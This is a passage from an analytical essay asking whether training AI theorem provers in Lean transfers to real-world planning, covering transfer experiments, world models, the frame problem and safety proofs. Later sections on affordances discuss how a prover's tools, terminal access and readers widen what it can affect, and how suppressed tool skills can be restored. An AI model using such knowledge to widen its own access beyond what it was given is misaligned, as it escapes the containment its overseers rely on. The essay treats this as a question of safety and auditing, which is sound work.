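*LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports some transfer from puzzles to mathematics. After training on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, the model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. More than half of this increase came from a single test. These results suggest that puzzles and mathematics share some skills, but they don't show that training a model on mathematics makes it better at planning.

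The best evidence for a benefit to planning comes from BoxNet, one of the puzzles in Reasoning Gym. In BoxNet, the model directs several agents on a grid so that they move colored boxes to matching targets. It has to write the plan itself. Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem:

| Model | Solved per attempt, before | Solved per attempt, after | Solved at least once in 1,024, before | Solved at least once in 1,024, after |
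|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34% | 51% |
| Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16% | 30% |

After training on mathematics, Qwen solved as many of the problems in 64 attempts as the original model had in 1,024. Better formatting is unlikely to explain all of this, because 1,024 attempts gave the original model many chances to write a readable answer. Gemma became slightly less successful on a typical attempt but solved nearly twice as many different problems.

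The number of problems solved can rise a lot even if the model has no new strategies. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes success ten times as likely on each attempt, that chance rises to 64%. The problem may then look newly solvable, although the model could occasionally solve it before.

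The results are evidence that final-answer training in mathematics can help a model write plans, at least for BoxNet. They don't show whether the trained models chose better moves or only kept better track of the boxes. BoxNet is also a written puzzle with stated rules, which makes planning easier than it usually is in the real world.

### Acting in a simulated house and shop

Tests in which a model acts, sees what happens and acts again are closer to real planning. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these. ALFWorld describes a household in text, and the model has to complete chores by giving commands, such as to open a cupboard or pick up a mug. WebShop is a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. A purchase that meets only some of the requirements earns partial credit.

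The experiment compared four versions of Qwen3-4B-Base. One had no further training, and one was trained only on mathematics. The other two were trained on the same mathematics and on the games Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. One of these two got a reward only for winning a game, while the other got a reward for each good move, which Yuan and colleagues call a verifiable process reward.

In Sokoban, a program scored each move by searching for the shortest solutions from the current position. A move that began one of them earned 1 point, any other legal move earned 0, and an illegal or unreadable move earned –1. The programs for Sudoku and Minesweeper used the rules of those games in a similar way.

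| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial-credit score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34% | 8.33% | 0.93% |
| Mathematics only | 11.64% | 21.79% | 0.47% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for winning | 11.04% | 32.76% | 0.60% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.12% | 42.01% | 1.33% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the ALFWorld success rate by 10.3 percentage points, from about two of the 134 tasks to about 16. It also raised the WebShop score by 13.5 points, which means the model came closer to meeting the shopping instructions, but the number of completely correct purchases fell from about five in 500 to about two.

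Part of the ALFWorld gain may come from the model learning to give usable answers rather than from better planning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices, the base model scored 7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 35%. A model that often fails to pick one of four letters will probably also fail to type valid household commands.

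The game results separate the effects a little better, because the mathematics had already taught all three trained versions to answer. Adding games with a reward for each move almost doubled the WebShop score compared with mathematics alone, but raised the average on seven general-reasoning tests only from 49.3% to 52.8%. This suggests that practice at choosing moves taught the model something useful for acting that the mathematics had not.

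That interpretation is uncertain. The rewards for each move also penalized unreadable commands, so the games may have taught the model to write readable commands rather than to plan better. The versions that played games had extra training, and Yuan and colleagues did not match total computation across versions. Their margins of error come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. ALFWorld success also didn't improve when the games rewarded only winning.

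Even training on tool use may not transfer to other tool use. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, then tested it on telecom support, which it had not practiced. When training rewarded only the final outcome, the model's success rate on telecom tasks fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. When a stronger model guided it step by step during training, the success rate rose slightly, from 20.2% to 22.5%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three trials fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

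In *rStar2-Agent*, a Microsoft project, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed much of the problem with answer formats. Before any mathematical practice, they trained the Qwen3-14B base model to follow instructions, hold conversations and call tools, using examples without long reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 42,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. During this practice, the model could write Python code, run it, read the output and try again over several rounds, but its reward still depended only on the final answer.

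| Test | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.1% | 60.9% |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 63.1% | 60.8% |

The science score rose by almost 19 points, and the tool-use score fell by about two. This is the clearest case of mathematical training improving reasoning elsewhere without improving action. Formatting is a less likely explanation here than in the ALFWorld experiment, because the model could already follow instructions and call tools. Shang and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from mathematics transferred to science and unrelated abilities stayed about the same.

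But a tool-use score, too, reflects more than planning. A model can fail by giving the right tool the wrong input, and a short task may need hardly any planning. The result is evidence against a broad improvement in acting, but weaker evidence about long projects, where any gain in planning should be easiest to see.

### From final answers to formal proofs

No study appears to have trained a model on formal proofs and then tested whether it plans or acts better outside mathematics. The closest work is *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which uses large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to work with Lean and other tools. The model learns when to use each tool and how to respond to the results, much as rStar2-Agent did with Python, but the paper's aim is to improve formal proving.

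The experiments with final answers are an imperfect substitute for experiments with proofs, because training on proofs could teach more planning. A model trained on final answers can earn the full reward for a correct number even if its argument has gaps, while a prover earns nothing unless its proof is complete. A long proof may also require the prover to look much further ahead.

It could also transfer less. A model that solves problems in ordinary language practices the kind of writing it will need for a question about boxes and rooms, whereas a prover practices writing Lean. According to Cheng and colleagues, training affects a new task more strongly when the task shares more features with the training problems, and a Lean proof state probably shares few with a shopping instruction. The network also gets less practice at backtracking when hand-written search code does it.

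The models' earlier training also matters. A language model learns from general text that mugs are often in cupboards and that shoppers care about size and color. If training on mathematics raises its ALFWorld score, the training may only have helped it use this knowledge. A network trained solely on Lean would lack this knowledge, so the results for Qwen and Gemma are more relevant to provers built on general language models than to purpose-built ones.

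These models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models behind the strongest provers of 2026 are probably much larger. A larger model might transfer more because it has more strategies for training to select, but it might also gain less because it is already good at the planning tests. The experiments don't settle which effect would be stronger.

A better experiment would start with a model that already follows instructions reliably. Several copies would train on long Lean proofs, and several others would use the same amount of computation to correct short errors in Lean code. Both groups would learn to write precise formal text, but only the copies trained on proofs would need to choose steps far in advance. Researchers would then test all the copies on planning problems that need 5, 10, 20 or 40 actions. If the copies trained on proofs did better, and their advantage grew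 with the length of the plan, that would be good evidence that planning skill had transferred. If all the copies improved equally, the more likely explanation would be more careful reasoning or better formatting.

The training method that Simon and colleagues propose would suit this experiment because their model learns to write a plan from the problem alone, before it tries to solve anything. Researchers could collect its plans for problems outside mathematics before and after the Lean training, then have one separate program carry out both sets, so that any difference in success would come from the plans.

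## What the proof checker supplies in place of a world model

A tree-search prover doesn't have to predict what a tactic will do, because it can run the tactic in Lean and read the new proof state. Most planners need a world model for this, meaning a representation that predicts what follows from actions in some environment. Lean is an exact and complete model of its own environment, and every prover gets it for free. Someone opening a restaurant has nothing comparable:

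| | Prover in Lean | Person opening a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | Lean computes it exactly | An advertisement may attract a crowd or nobody |
| Current state | Lean lists every open goal and assumption | The landlord may be secretly selling the building |
| Undoing an action | The search reloads an earlier proof state | The money for the wrong oven is gone |
| Success | The kernel accepts the proof or rejects it | The owners may disagree about what counts as success |

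The proof checker gives the exact effect of each step, which limits the damage from a bad guess. If AlphaProof's value function misjudges a proof state, the search wastes time, but a dead end still can't pass as a proof. A planner with a wrong world model can choose a plan that fails in practice even though the model predicted it would succeed.

Some actions in the world may not have a definite result to predict. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) imagine asking someone how he would feel if he challenged a man to a duel. He might reply that it depends on what had made him do something so unlike him. They conclude that the result of an action is defined only within a representation of the world.

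*Hidden facts* can make a correct plan useless. In another of their examples, a person who wants to open a safe can easily prove that dialing its combination will open it, but the proof doesn't help someone who doesn't know the combination. In Lean, the prover has access to every assumption and only has to work out what follows from them.

A prover working in Lean can retry as often as its search budget allows, because failed attempts don't change the theorem. In the real world, an attempt can change the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so a good safety record may stop being a reliable guide to future safety.

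A proof checker's verdict can be certain only if success is stated precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI must never harm a human. A formal version needs definitions of harm and causation, and neither is easy to write in general.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates sequential decision-making into three cases. In the first, the planner knows the rules and sees the full state. In the second, it knows the rules but must estimate part of the state, and in the third, it must learn the rules. Proof search in Lean belongs to the first case, while opening a restaurant requires both estimating part of the state and learning the rules.

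### Why the rules of the world are hard to write down

McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The *epistemological* part represents the world in a form from which the solution to a problem follows, and the *heuristic* part finds the solution. They thought most AI research up to 1969 had dealt with the heuristic part. A prover's skill is heuristic too, since someone else has already written the axioms and the theorem.

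McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove from axioms that a phone call would succeed. A person who has a phone and a phone book looks up a friend's number and dials it. The friend is listed in the book and is at home. It seems to follow that the two will talk, but McCarthy and Hayes could not derive this because their axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the phone disappear or the friend leave home.

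This is the frame problem, which also caused trouble for Green's planner. With n actions and m facts that can change, someone might have to write mn statements about what stays the same, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000 statements. STRIPS avoided this by assuming that every fact stays the same unless the action's description says it changes, but such a rule has exceptions. Moving a chair normally doesn't change its color, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

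The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* says that researchers have more or less solved the technical frame problem with other kinds of logic. A wider problem of relevance remains. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, while the teapot and the room temperature stay as they were. The robot needs to recognize that the spoon has moved without checking every fact it knows. A prover has a milder version of this problem when it searches Mathlib for useful lemmas. Missing one may keep it from finding a proof, but can't make it wrong about the proof state.

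The second difficulty with the phone call is that the plan can fail in many ways, even if looking up a number changes nothing. Someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the phone company may have misprinted it, the caller may be blind, or the friend may suddenly fall ill. McCarthy and Hayes could add a condition to exclude each of these, but they could always think of more.

McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription*, and illustrated it with an old puzzle, *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there. AI researchers usually describe each position by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution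 takes 11 crossings.

McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. After a new version excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When the solver hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

In the three-number version, no bridge or sea monster can appear, so the puzzle becomes a fixed formal game. McCarthy wanted a program to make this simplification itself. His method, *circumscription*, assumes that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. He notes that a puzzle solver can rely on this assumption, but someone at a real river can treat it only as a hypothesis. It is therefore sensible to look for a bridge at a real river. A prover receives its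 problem after someone has decided what to leave out, so proving theorems gives it little practice at making that decision.

### Errors over a long plan

An approximate world model may be good enough for a short plan and useless for a long one. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it predicts all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
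|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Lean's predictions about its own proof states are exact, so a proof can have thousands of steps without any loss of this kind.

The table is too pessimistic for many real plans. Errors tend to cluster, so a model that is wrong only about one supplier does no harm to a plan that avoids that supplier. Many errors also concern things that don't matter to the plan. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a task on a website often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting an order form. A model that gets this step right can be good enough for the task even if it is badly wrong about the rest of the site.

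Planners can also look at the results and plan again. A driver who can find a new route after a wrong turn needs a model that is accurate for only the next few turns. The 37% applies to someone who memorizes 100 turns and drives without looking. Replanning helps less when the error can't be undone, as when a company signs a bad contract.

Searching more widely can make model errors more harmful. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, only one of which would work, and its model is wrong about 1% of them. About ten bad plans will look good, along with the one that works. If the planner picks at random from the plans that look good, it has roughly a one in 11 chance of success. A prover that picks false lemmas has a similar problem, but the kernel will never accept a proof that relies on them. In the real world, people may discover the mistake only after they have carried out the plan.

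### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero needed the rules of chess to compute the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, in which DeepMind removed this requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs differ mainly in where the search gets its model.

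MuZero learns three functions:

1. The first turns what the program has observed, such as a Go board or a game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are good and how the game will go.

The tree search then runs entirely on hidden states. The model is trained to predict moves, rewards and results accurately. Training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board, so it can leave out information that doesn't affect these predictions. This avoids much of the work of describing the world.

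MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best program that had no world model on 42 of 57 Atari video games. Its learned model of Go was accurate enough that searching with it for ten seconds per move worked as well as searching with the real rules, even though searches during training had taken about 0.1 seconds.

Search helped much less in the Atari games, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned models may have been less accurate there. MuZero also played these games well with almost no search, so its policy had apparently already learned most of what search could add.

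*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested the learned model by removing the policy's guidance from the search, so that the search no longer favored moves the policy rated highly. In all but one of the games tested, this hurt the search more with the learned model than with the true rules. A likely reason is that MuZero had trained mostly on moves its policy rated highly, and so had learned little about what other moves do. A new goal often calls for unusual moves, so a planner with a learned model could do worst on new goals.

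MuZero learned rules that were good enough to plan with, which is a serious objection to the claim that provers can't plan in the real world because nobody has exact rules for it. But its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, in games that had a clear score and that the program could restart at will, and nobody can practice a company merger that way.

### What a capable agent must know about its environment

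A system can also learn a model of its environment without anyone building one into it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned one.

Their theorem concerns goals made up of several subgoals in a fixed order, such as going to the workshop, fetching a part and then bringing it back. The *depth* of a goal is its number of subgoals. A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences, in which case completing any one of them is enough. The theorem assumes the following:

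- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always has at least two possible actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action has a particular result never changes.
- The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

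Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only ask the agent what it would do, given various goals, can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 25 percentage points of the truth for n = 10, and within 7.5 points for n = 100. The estimate improves as the agent becomes able to achieve deeper goals.

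The method offers the agent bets about its environment. Suppose a robot's push moves a box to the right place 70% of the time. The robot chooses between a left button, which wins the bet if at most six of its next ten pushes work, and a right button, which wins if more than six work. The right button has a 65% chance of winning, so a competent robot presses it. If the dividing line is seven pushes instead of six, the left button has a 62% chance, so the robot presses that one. Anyone who sees the robot switch buttons between six and seven can infer that a push works about 70% of the time, without watching any pushes.

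The bound is weak for rare events. If an event's probability P is 1%, then with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 the estimate may be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might make the same choices even if the event were impossible. A very capable agent could therefore be unaware that a rare disaster can happen.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about P. The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps.

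The method seems to tolerate some violations of the theorem's demanding assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Lu and colleagues (2026) show that the result's last assumption is hard to satisfy for long plans. For any fixed standard, an agent that isn't optimal and always makes the same choice in a given state for a given goal will fall short at some depth.

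Lu and colleagues therefore certify the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. In the case above, with P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, their bound on the error is 3.7 points instead of 7.5. But their procedure requires the true value of P to issue a certificate, so it can confirm the agent's knowledge only if somebody has already measured P.

These results imply at most that a prover has a model of the proof environment. A prover that could achieve a wide range of goals in Lean would need a model of what tactics do, but not of the world outside Lean. Even the conclusion about Lean doesn't strictly follow, because Lean has infinitely many proof states and many of them can't be reached from one another. In a tree-search prover, the information about what tactics do may also be in Lean rather than in the network.

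A prover that writes a whole proof at once sees none of the intermediate proof states while writing, so it probably has to keep track of what Lean would display. It may therefore have learned a better model of Lean than AlphaProof's network has. The theorem can't confirm this, because it implies nothing about an agent that makes only one choice.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that a warning light in a factory is always on when the pressure is high. An agent that knows how each of its actions affects the light and the pressure can achieve any goal concerning them, without knowing whether the pressure turns on the light or the light's circuit raises the pressure. It does need to know this after someone replaces the light with a different model. So even a prover that could achieve every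 possible goal in Lean might lack the knowledge to adapt to a modified Lean, and it would have learned nothing about a factory.

Both sides of the debate can use the theorem. An agent with an accurate model of its environment has, in principle, the information it needs to pursue any well-defined goal there, which supports the claim that planning skill is general. But Richens and colleagues also infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and training on Lean doesn't provide such a model.

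### Knowledge of the world from pretraining

The reply is most convincing for a network trained only on Lean. But the strongest provers rely on language models, and much of the text those models learned from describes what people did and what happened next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* has a section on language models as implicit world models.

Such a model handles the problems that troubled McCarthy and Hayes fairly well. Asked why a phone call might fail, it will probably mention a dead battery or a wrong number, and is unlikely to mention a sea monster. Asked what moves when a robot picks up a cup with a spoon in it, it will probably include the spoon. Nobody has to write rules of relevance for it, because its training data includes many accounts in which people mentioned only what mattered. It can also put its knowledge into formal language, since a model that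 translates mathematical problems into Lean could translate a description of a warehouse into axioms in a similar way.

This only partly answers the reply for these provers. The knowledge is approximate, and no kernel rejects a false belief about warehouses, so errors can build up over a long plan. The text also covers warehouses in general, while a planner may need to know which shelf in this warehouse is broken, and someone has to look to find that out.

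Training on proofs could make a model better at using its knowledge of the world, even though it doesn't add to that knowledge. The experiments on mathematical training found small, inconsistent gains of this kind. If larger models show larger gains, training a language model to prove theorems could also make it a better real-world planner.

### Theorems about a world model

In guaranteed-safe AI, as in Green's method, the theorem supplies the knowledge of the world. How much planning the prover has to do depends on the theorem's statement.

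For example, a water tank might hold 10 units. In the world model, 0, 1 or 2 units flow in each minute. An open valve drains 3 units a minute. The policy opens the valve whenever the level is 7 or higher, and the safety specification requires the level to stay at or below 10.

To prove that this policy is safe, the prover considers two cases. If the level is 6 or lower, the valve is closed and the level can reach at most 8 in the next minute. If the level is between 7 and 10, the valve is open, so at least one more unit flows out than in. A level that starts at 10 or lower therefore stays there for any number of minutes. The prover didn't have to choose how to control the tank, because the policy already specified that.

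The theorem could instead claim that a safe policy *exists*. The prover has to find one, for instance by choosing the level at which the valve opens. Any level from 1 to 9 works. If it opened only at 10, the valve would still be closed at level 9, and the tank could reach 11. This is the same kind of choice as finding m in the odd-number example, but here the answer is an instruction for operating real equipment. For a power grid, the answer might be an entire control program.

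In symbols, with π for the policy and w for everything the policy doesn't control, such as the inflow, the two claims are

*given π:* for every w, the system stays safe;

*to be found:* there is a π such that for every w, the system stays safe.

The second claim requires planning about the world as well as the model allows. McCarthy and Hayes described programs for both roles. Their *reasoning program* looks for a strategy that it can prove will work, then carries it out. Their *Missouri program*, whose motto is "Show me", only checks proofs that a person gives it, but also acts once it has verified one. A prover that verifies a given policy is between the two, since it has to find the proof but not the strategy.

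Verifying a policy isn't always easier than finding one. An unsafe policy has no safety proof, and a complicated policy can be safe for reasons that are very hard to find, while a simple policy for the same equipment might be easy to both find and verify. A proof that a policy exists also doesn't always provide one. In the board game Hex, a short proof shows that the first player can always win, but not how. Someone who wants a usable plan has to ask for a proof that constructs it.

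A disproof of the claim that the given policy is safe describes only an inflow that makes this policy fail. But a disproof of the claim that no sequence of valve settings can make the tank overflow is a plan for an overflow, so a developer worried about misuse has good reason to prefer theorems about specific policies.

The world model a safety proof needs can also differ from the one a planner would choose. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather it include too many possible effects than too few. Suppose the real inflow is always 1 unit a minute. The safety proof is still valid for the real tank, because the model's range of 0 to 2 includes 1. But if the fire service needs the tank to hold 9 units by noon, the prover can't show that closing the valve will achieve this, even though the real tank would fill easily, because the model allows for the possibility of zero inflow.

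A deliberately cautious model is better for proving that something bad will never happen than for proving that a plan will succeed. This gives some protection against a person who wants to use the model to cause harm, because many of the harmful outcomes the model allows would never occur. The protection shrinks if the developers need a numerical guarantee, such as a 0.1% limit on the chance of an overflow. They then have to estimate how likely each inflow is, and those estimates are also useful for planning.

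Even if a prover is restricted to given policies, somebody still has to design them, and that takes planning. An engineer can design a policy for a water tank. For an AI system that runs a power grid or a hospital, finding a good policy may be much harder than proving anything about it, and whatever finds it will have to be good at planning in the real world.

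## What a prover can act on

A system could be very good at finding policies for a power grid and still be unable to turn off a light if it isn't connected to the equipment. Safety researchers use the term *affordances* for the actions that a system's situation makes available to it.

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a person, and a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube can't grasp a ten-inch one. An affordance can exist even if no one uses it.

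Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, apply the word to AI systems. A system's available affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as internet access or a program that runs its code. They separate three kinds of capability:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if someone gave it the means.
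- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

For example, a language model that can't add six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find an online calculator, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities. A language model inside a search that accepts only tactics may have the absolute capability to write an email, but it lacks the contextual capability to send one. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another.

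Papers use the term "affordance" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts a system's components and design as affordances, and running code as a capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Sharkey and colleagues' meaning but treats permissions separately. For example, a prover may need to run code to compile a Lean file, but its developer can still deny that code internet access.

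### A skill that proof training suppressed

A prover's current behavior can be a poor guide to what it could do with more access. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which was built by training the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then applying reinforcement learning in Lean. The original model scored 89.4% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of whether models can call software tools correctly. After the proof training, it scored 4.6%. The prover hardly ever produced a valid tool call, even when the prompt explicitly told it to use tools.

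Chung and colleagues then trained it on 100 worked examples of proving theorems with a search tool for Mathlib. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples involved general-purpose software tools. With 32 attempts per problem, its success rate rose from 21.5% to 25.8% on ProofNet, a set of theorems, but fell from 84.0% to 82.0% on MiniF2F.

The 100 examples were chosen from a pool of 18,000 and repeated 128 times in training. Even so, 100 examples about Mathlib can't teach a model much about other software. The original skill must have mostly survived the proof training, and the examples brought it back into use.

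This is a rare direct measurement of how training on formal proofs affects a skill outside mathematics, and the immediate effect was very harmful. But calling a tool correctly takes little planning, so the result doesn't show whether the model also became worse at planning.

A developer who sees a prover ignore its tools therefore can't assume it would still ignore them after a little more training. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power could restore its skill with tools. The risk is smaller for a network like NanoProof's, which learned only from mathematical text and Lean and so never had a general skill with tools.

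### Four ways to connect a prover

The reply to the argument that provers are planners assumes that a proof assistant supplies exact rules and a closed set of moves (R1) and that the world supplies neither (R2). How far these premises apply to a particular system depends on what the system can read and what happens to its output.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What it can change outside the proof |
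|---|---|---|---|
| Search limited to tactics | Open goals and their assumptions | Tactics | Almost nothing except its use of computing time |
| Model that writes whole Lean files | A Lean file and feedback on earlier attempts | Lean code | Whatever a program in the file can affect on that computer |
| Model with a terminal and library search | Also search results, files and the output of commands | Also searches, edits and commands | Files, installed software and anything else its account can reach |
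| General model with wider access | Any request, document or message | Text, code, commands and messages | Anything its tools and permissions allow |

AlphaProof and NanoProof search only over tactics. Both premises hold for them, and R2 hardly matters because these provers cannot act on anything outside Lean.

This restriction depends on the software that enforces it. People can write new tactics as programs, so the developer must ensure that the accepted tactics affect only the proof state. Kripner and Straka also found that the software connecting NanoProof to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they verify every finished proof separately.

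*Model that writes whole Lean files.* In the system from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model receives a complete Lean file and the name of the theorem to prove, then writes new code. On its next attempt, it sees its earlier reasoning, the code, and feedback from either the compiler or another AI agent that reviews the code.

A Lean file can contain ordinary programs as well as proofs. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean users write statements, proofs and ordinary programs in the same functional programming language. Lean's own theorem-proving component is written in that language, and users can change Lean's syntax and behavior. The effects a program in the file could have depend on the computer that runs it. It could have few lasting effects on a machine that has no network connection and that the developer erases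 after each attempt, but it might have more on a researcher's laptop.

R1 still holds for the proof, because an independent kernel applies the same exact rules whatever else is in the file. But those rules determine only whether a proof is valid, and don't describe everything the model's code might do.

In *h1* (2026), the model has a terminal and builds a proof by editing a working file, which compiles automatically after every successful edit. It can also search Mathlib's source code, look up unfamiliar definitions and run short experiments in Lean without changing the working file.

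The agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) have tools that affect more of the computer. They can download a compiled copy of Mathlib, delete files left over from earlier builds, restart Lean and install a different version of it. Each tool still has a narrow purpose, whereas a terminal can run any program that the model's account has permission to run.

R1 now covers only the steps the kernel checks, and R2 describes part of the prover's surroundings. Nobody can list in advance every command a model might type, and a command's effect may depend on files or computers the model hasn't seen. One of the tensor-network tools refreshes Lean when its error messages no longer match the latest edits. A tactic search never has this problem, because the proof state it reads is always current. A model with these tools has to consider whether the proof is wrong or the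 information it has is out of date, which is a small example of the hidden facts that make real-world planning hard.

Yudkowsky said that Ngo's hypothetical planner would need only one more line of shell command to carry out its plans, and a model with a terminal can type that line itself.

A general model with wider access may both prove theorems and answer email. R1 is true of Lean but irrelevant to email. R2 is still true, but it no longer separates the system from the world, because the model has to act without exact rules, as people do.

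According to the reply, skill at planning inside a proof assistant isn't necessarily usable outside it. That may be true even of this model, but it doesn't limit what the model can do, because proofs are only one source of its skill. The model has also learned about the world from text, and its developers may have trained it to use tools on long tasks.

A developer can move the same network from a tactic search to a terminal without changing its weights. Its absolute capabilities stay the same, but its contextual capabilities may increase greatly, so Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any proposal to change a system's affordances, as well as proposals to release a new model. They also note that a model training on a fixed collection of text can affect almost nothing at the time, even though its absolute capabilities may be growing quickly.

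### People who read the proofs

A prover that can only apply tactics can still affect the world through people who read its proofs and act on them. Sharkey and colleagues count monitors and the people looking at them among the interfaces through which a system can have effects. Gibson thought other people and animals offer the richest affordances.

People can learn about real equipment or software from a prover. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* describes a Lean model that the French company Mistral trained mainly for mathematics. According to Mistral, it solves 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. In a test on 57 open-source projects, it also found five previously unknown bugs. Even if the model has no access to the software in use, a programmer who reads about such a bug can fix it, and an attacker could exploit it.

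The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, shows how much people can do with a purely mathematical result. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best known arrangement, a rescaled square grid, gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for a constant C. The exponent is greater than 1, but the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement.

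On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. Erdős's grid corresponds to the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, in which many more differences have length 1.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it solved this one. The proof was in ordinary mathematical language, and mathematicians checked it by reading it. Neither they nor OpenAI mention a check in a proof assistant, so the model was not a prover in the strict sense.

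*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter and more general version of the argument. After reading the original, Will Sawin of Princeton saw that a construction using many prime numbers could use only one. He also showed that δ can be as large as 0.014, whereas the model's proof gave no specific value.

Another contributor, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample. That hint might take only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and trying to disprove the conjecture had never occurred to him. He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short.

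A developer who worries that a proof could contain a harmful plan might confine the prover by letting people see only whether the kernel accepted the proof. That would hide the plan, but the output could still do harm, because an expert who knows that something is possible has a much better idea of where to look.

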